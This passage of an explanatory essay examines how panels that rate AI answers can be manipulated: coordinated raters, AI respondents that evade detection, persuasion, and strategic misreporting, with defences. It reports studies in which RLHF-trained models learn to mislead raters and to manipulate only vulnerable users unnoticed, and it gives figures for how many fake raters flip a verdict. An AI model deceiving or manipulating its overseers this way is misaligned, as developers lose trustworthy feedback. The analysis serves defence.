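Raters on the real platform have also tried to coordinate. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that X published about three hours after it was proposed. Someone then used a messaging channel to ask its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it was no longer public. The timing suggests the campaign worked, although other new ratings could have contributed.

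The simulation doesn't show how easily a group could do this today, because Truong and colleagues had to make assumptions about how people rate and X has since changed its code. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a joint project between Stanford University and X, studied coordinated rating in a simulated environment, and X introduced protections before the results were published. In Laprevotte's tests, switching to publication by precedent made it harder for coordinated accounts to block a note but easier for them to get one published.

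### What would carry over to rating AI answers

A developer could apply the same formula to ratings of a chatbot's answers. It would correct for lenient and harsh annotators and distinguish answers that appeal to one camp from those that appeal to several, without data on anyone's politics. The developer could then train the chatbot on the helpfulness term instead of the average rating. Recruiting more people from one camp would no longer be enough to change which answer scored higher.

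But the developer would need far more ratings than usual. Half of all Community Notes have at least 26 ratings, while three people labelled each post in the HateXplain dataset. With X's penalty, three perfect ratings would give an answer a helpfulness score of only about 0.21. Annotators would also have to judge many of the same answers, or the algorithm couldn't compare their viewpoints.

Training on approval from both camps could also weaken the link between approval and accuracy. X already has an AI system, the Community Writer, trained partly on data about which notes people found helpful. It drafts several versions of a note, submits those most likely to succeed, and deletes notes that are doing badly. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, according to Miller and colleagues. It also searches for sources and checks some of them, so its success may come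 partly from better research. But Miller and colleagues measured success by raters' approval, and the 97% accuracy figure comes from a study published before X admitted AI writers. So it is unclear whether notes are still as accurate now that an AI system selects wording likely to win approval.

The biggest difference is that Community Notes can decline to give a verdict. *Fact-check?* (2026) audited the code in August 2026 and found that it publishes only notes that call a post misleading, so Community Notes doesn't have to confirm that a true post is true. A chatbot has to say something when a parent asks about spacing out vaccines. If the developer leaves disputed answers out of training, the chatbot will still answer from whatever it learned elsewhere.

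If the developer instead rewards the answer with the highest helpfulness score, a vague one may win, as it can under Borda count and group-aware consensus. To train the chatbot to give a definite answer, the developer would need another way to settle the question, such as specialists or a source that both camps accept.

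## What happens when the pool of evaluators is manipulated

Every method described so far starts from overseers' judgments. In a manipulated pool, someone has altered those judgments to change the verdict. Suppose a group that campaigns for spaced-out vaccine schedules wants a chatbot to recommend them. It could fill the annotator pool with its own members, or with software that poses as people. It could persuade existing annotators. Or annotators who share its aims could misreport what they think, for example by marking down a reply they know to be accurate. The developer would see the same ratings in each case but would need different defences. An identity check, for example, can keep out fake annotators but not real ones who believe a falsehood.

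### How many false members it takes

In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about plans to restrict disposable vapes. The health department later identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as coming from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Across all responses, 81.3% opposed the restrictions. Among those the department accepted as genuine, 79.6% supported them, as Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports. The department excluded the bot responses before deciding. The researchers could not check its classification, and nobody knows who sent the excluded responses or whether the senders used AI.

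A much smaller campaign could have had the same effect. If a share p of genuine raters are right, and false raters make up a share x of the enlarged pool and all choose the wrong answer, the share of correct votes is p(1 − x). The majority is wrong once

x > 1 − 1/(2p)

In the two-group panel that was right by 56% to 44%, the threshold is about 11%. If the panel had 1,000 genuine annotators, adding 121 false ones would reverse its verdict.

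| Genuine raters who are right | False raters needed, as a share of the enlarged pool |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 56% | 11% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% |

By the same formula, bots would have needed to make up only 37% of the responses to the vaping consultation to outvote everyone else. Polarised pools are easier to manipulate because their members' votes partly cancel out, which leaves a small margin.

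Setting a fixed share of the panel for each group doesn't prevent manipulation if people can lie about which group they belong to. Suppose the developer keeps the panel at 60% from group A, which is usually right, and 40% from group B. False raters who claim to belong to A replace people who would mostly have voted correctly, so they need only 7% of the panel to win the vote. If they claimed to belong to B, they could fill all of B's places and still lose.

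### AI systems that pass as people

Survey researchers often try to screen out fake respondents with attention checks, simple questions meant to catch careless people and crude bots. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI system that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 people, between 10 and 52 false respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. When told to favour one party, the system still reported the political affiliation Westwood had assigned it, so a sample containing such respondents could look balanced.

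Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where a company monitors each account over time for suspicious patterns. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't check the results. One of them works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, but their distinction is reasonable.

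The problem seems to vary greatly between platforms. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI systems and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that worked best. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Some of those who failed were probably real people who had looked up or pasted in their answers.

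A study funded by Prolific found even less AI use. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The flagged responses probably came from older, simpler bots, because they were of poor quality, while the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly all measures. However, outsiders can't examine Prolific's detection tool, and no detection tool can count the systems it misses.

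Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who had full knowledge of their tests to design an AI system, and the tests never caught it. Running the system cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1, so nobody would use it to make money. But someone who wants to change what a popular chatbot tells parents about vaccines may be willing to pay. At that price, 121 responses would cost about $750, although getting that many accounts into a well-run pool would be much harder than you'd expect from the price.

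### Real annotators who let a chatbot decide

A genuine annotator can also pass the work to a chatbot. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used AI on a task summarising research abstracts. In a later study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to do so cut use by about half. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a more recent pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, although people also copy text for other reasons. All three figures come from writing tasks. Choosing between two replies takes only a click, so using AI saves annotators less work there, but it also leaves less evidence.

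Annotators who use AI may give better answers individually and still make the panel worse. Suppose 100 annotators are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. Their majority is almost always right. Now suppose 40 of them copy the same chatbot, which is right 90% of the time. The annotators' average accuracy rises to 78%, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 90%. When the chatbot is wrong, at least 51 of the other 60 annotators would have to be right to outvote its users, which happens less than 1% of the time. If the developer is also training that chatbot, the chatbot's own answers count toward its evaluation, and the panel will approve many of its mistakes.

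### Open enrolment and random invitation

Anyone can sign up for an open panel, which makes it easy for one person to join many times. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers in Western Australia advertised on social media and through professional groups in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

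With random invitation, the organiser chooses people from a list, such as all home addresses in a country, and nobody else can take part. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on fake respondents, from May 2026, compares what a cheat could earn from open surveys and from Pew's own panel. Someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 open surveys a day at $1 a survey, could make $30,000 a month. Panel members each have one account and take fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11, so a cheat on the panel could make about $22 a month.

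Random invitation also deters people who don't care about the money. To supply 11% of a randomly chosen panel, a group would have to control about 11% of the people who accept invitations, and it couldn't reach that share by signing up more often. Westwood thinks samples drawn from addresses are probably immune to fake respondents, and *Public opinion trends in American society* adds that face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the concern.

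Randomly recruited people also seem to give better answers. Among adults under 30, Gallup found an average of 1.1 signs of poor data, such as inconsistent answers, per person in its randomly recruited panel, compared with 3.5 in open samples. But a randomly invited person can still ask a chatbot what to answer. Random invitation is also slow and expensive, and a developer who needs toxicologists can't find many by writing to random addresses.

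### Changing what overseers believe

Persuading a genuine rater shifts the vote more than adding a false one, because it removes a correct vote as well as adding a wrong one. In the panel of 1,000 annotators, 61 people would have to change their minds to reverse the verdict, about half the number of false raters needed.

One conversation with an AI system can meaningfully change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training to persuade increased the models' effect by up to 51%, and different instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination would move people by 15.9 points on a 100-point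 scale of agreement, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. When they contacted some participants again a month later, around 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When they told GPT-4o to persuade by giving people a lot of information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Models apparently ran out of true facts when they tried to include more. The falsehoods themselves did not seem to persuade people, since telling a model to make things up did not clearly make it more persuasive.

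By June 2026, AI systems had become more persuasive than human experts in written conversation (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The paper's experiments measured political opinions, so they don't show how many annotators would change a factual rating. People may also resist persuasion more when they care about the subject or know that somebody wants to influence their verdict.

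AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants talked with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true. Whether an AI's persuasion helps or harms an overseer therefore depends on whether the AI has the facts right.

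### How a chatbot can create agreement on a falsehood

Many overseers will look up facts by asking a chatbot, perhaps the same one they are evaluating. If it is wrong, they can end up agreeing on its mistake. In the earlier example, two groups guessed how much of a country's electricity came from wind, and the right answer was 20%. Suppose everyone now asks a chatbot, which says 30%, and moves their guess four fifths of the way towards that answer.

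| | Before asking | After asking |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's guess | 22% | 28.4% |
| Group B's guess | 12% | 26.4% |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 2 points |
| Average guess | 17% | 27.4% |
| Error of the average | 3 points | 7.4 points |

The groups now nearly agree, but their joint estimate is more than twice as far from the truth as before. The chatbot has replaced the two groups' different offsets, which partly cancelled out, with one that everyone shares.

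To a developer, this would look like a healthy shared baseline. Annotators would agree more often, and the gap between political groups would shrink. An algorithm like the one behind Community Notes would score the answer as appealing to both camps. Overseers would even settle disputes the same way, by consulting the same chatbot. All of this could happen without anyone intending it. If a chatbot picks up a misconception from its training data and passes it on to annotators, they will approve answers that repeat it, and the next round of training will reinforce it.

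Training on human approval can make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that it can make a model more convincing without making it more often correct. When they rewarded the model for correct answers instead, it became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell, in part because its explanations weren't convincing. Later work suggests that the harm can fall on a small part of the pool. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally, so a developer who checked a random sample of conversations might not notice.

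A developer could test whether a chatbot is causing overseers to agree by using a control group, as in deliberative polls. Some overseers, chosen at random, would judge without using the chatbot. If they agreed with each other much less than the overseers who used it, the chatbot would be the likely source of the agreement. The developer would still need evidence from outside the chatbot to tell whether it had informed people or misled them. It may also become hard to find overseers who haven't absorbed a chatbot's view of the subject.

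### Raters who misreport what they think

Even a pool of real and well-informed people can produce a bad verdict if they rate strategically. Volunteers on X have tried to coordinate their ratings to remove a note, and the surprisingly popular rule gives people a reason to misstate their predictions. Strategic answers can also distort an ordinary average. Suppose five annotators rate how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 100, and their honest answers are 40, 50, 50, 60 and 70. The average is 54. If the annotator who prefers 70 reports 100 instead, the average rises to 60. The median, or middle answer, stays at 50 however high that person's answer is.

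A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods of training on human feedback are not strategyproof. A single strategic rater can pull the trained model substantially away from what the raters as a whole want.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof rule can do k times worse than the best possible result. One such rule picks a rater at random and uses that person's favourite answer, so nobody has a reason to lie. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 10 points to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise answer is worth 9 points to everybody. The rule gives a total benefit of only 10 points, while the compromise would have given 90. To find the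 compromise, the developer would have to ask how much each rater likes each answer, and raters could then exaggerate.

This loss is a worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule that estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes a median, and stays cautious where there is little data. The rule is approximately strategyproof, and its outcome approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. These findings assume that a simple linear formula can describe each rater's preferences and that the ratings cover the kinds of answers the trained model might give. The second assumption is hard to meet for a chatbot, which can produce answers unlike anything the raters have seen.

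"Best" here also means best by the raters' own preferences. If most raters sincerely but wrongly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier, a strategyproof rule will reproduce their mistake. Removing the incentive to lie helps on a factual question only if honest answers tend to be right.

### What the defences catch

Identity checks meant to keep out false members can remove the wrong people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of screening 11,114 people in an open online survey from November 2024. The first used trap questions, such as whether the person had ever visited the International Space Station, and 10% said they had. The second was a commercial service that screens people before a survey starts. The third asked for a name and address and kept only people who could be found in a database of US voters.

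| Screening | Share of sample removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 varied questions | Gave a problematic written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% |
| Commercial service | 48% | 2% | 5% |
| Match with voter database | 64% | 12% | about 12% |

Matching names made one measure worse. People who refused to give their details were less likely to answer yes to nearly everything (3%) than people who agreed (12%), so the check removed many careful respondents who valued their privacy. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter. A stricter check, such as inspecting a passport, might work better, but it would probably also put off more genuine people.

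Limiting how many ratings each person can supply, or how far one person can move the result, protects against a single determined rater. The limit does little if that person controls a hundred accounts, so it needs reliable identity checks. It also doesn't stop a large group. In the panel of 1,000, a majority vote already gives each rater an equal say, yet 121 false raters can reverse the result.

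Developers often mix questions with known answers into annotation tasks and remove annotators who get them wrong. This catches simple bots and people who click at random. But a capable AI system can answer the test questions correctly, and so can a rater who intends to misreport only on vaccines. Annotators who sincerely believe something false about vaccines will also pass if the test questions are about geography.

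The developer could test annotators on vaccines instead, but then the screening depends on who writes the answer key. Suppose 90% of group A and 5% of group B in the 60–40 pool answer a test question correctly. If the key is right, the annotators who pass are 96% from A. If the key contains the false answer, those who pass are 86% from B. One disputed question can turn a mixed pool into a nearly uniform one. Even a correct key can cause trouble, because members of group A may usually be wrong on the next subject.

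An official answer key can also change, as the CDC's position on autism did. Paying for accuracy, giving more weight to people with good track records, and checking whether a chatbot has misled its overseers all rely on a key too, so they have the same weaknesses. Random invitation, identity checks and limits on each person's influence still work when the answers are in dispute, but they only ensure that the ratings come from separate, real people and can't show whether those people have been told the truth.

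A partial solution is to test annotators on questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how many measles cases a state will report next month. Annotators couldn't look up the answers, and the developer couldn't choose an answer key that favors one side. For the test to work, both sides would still have to accept the state's count.
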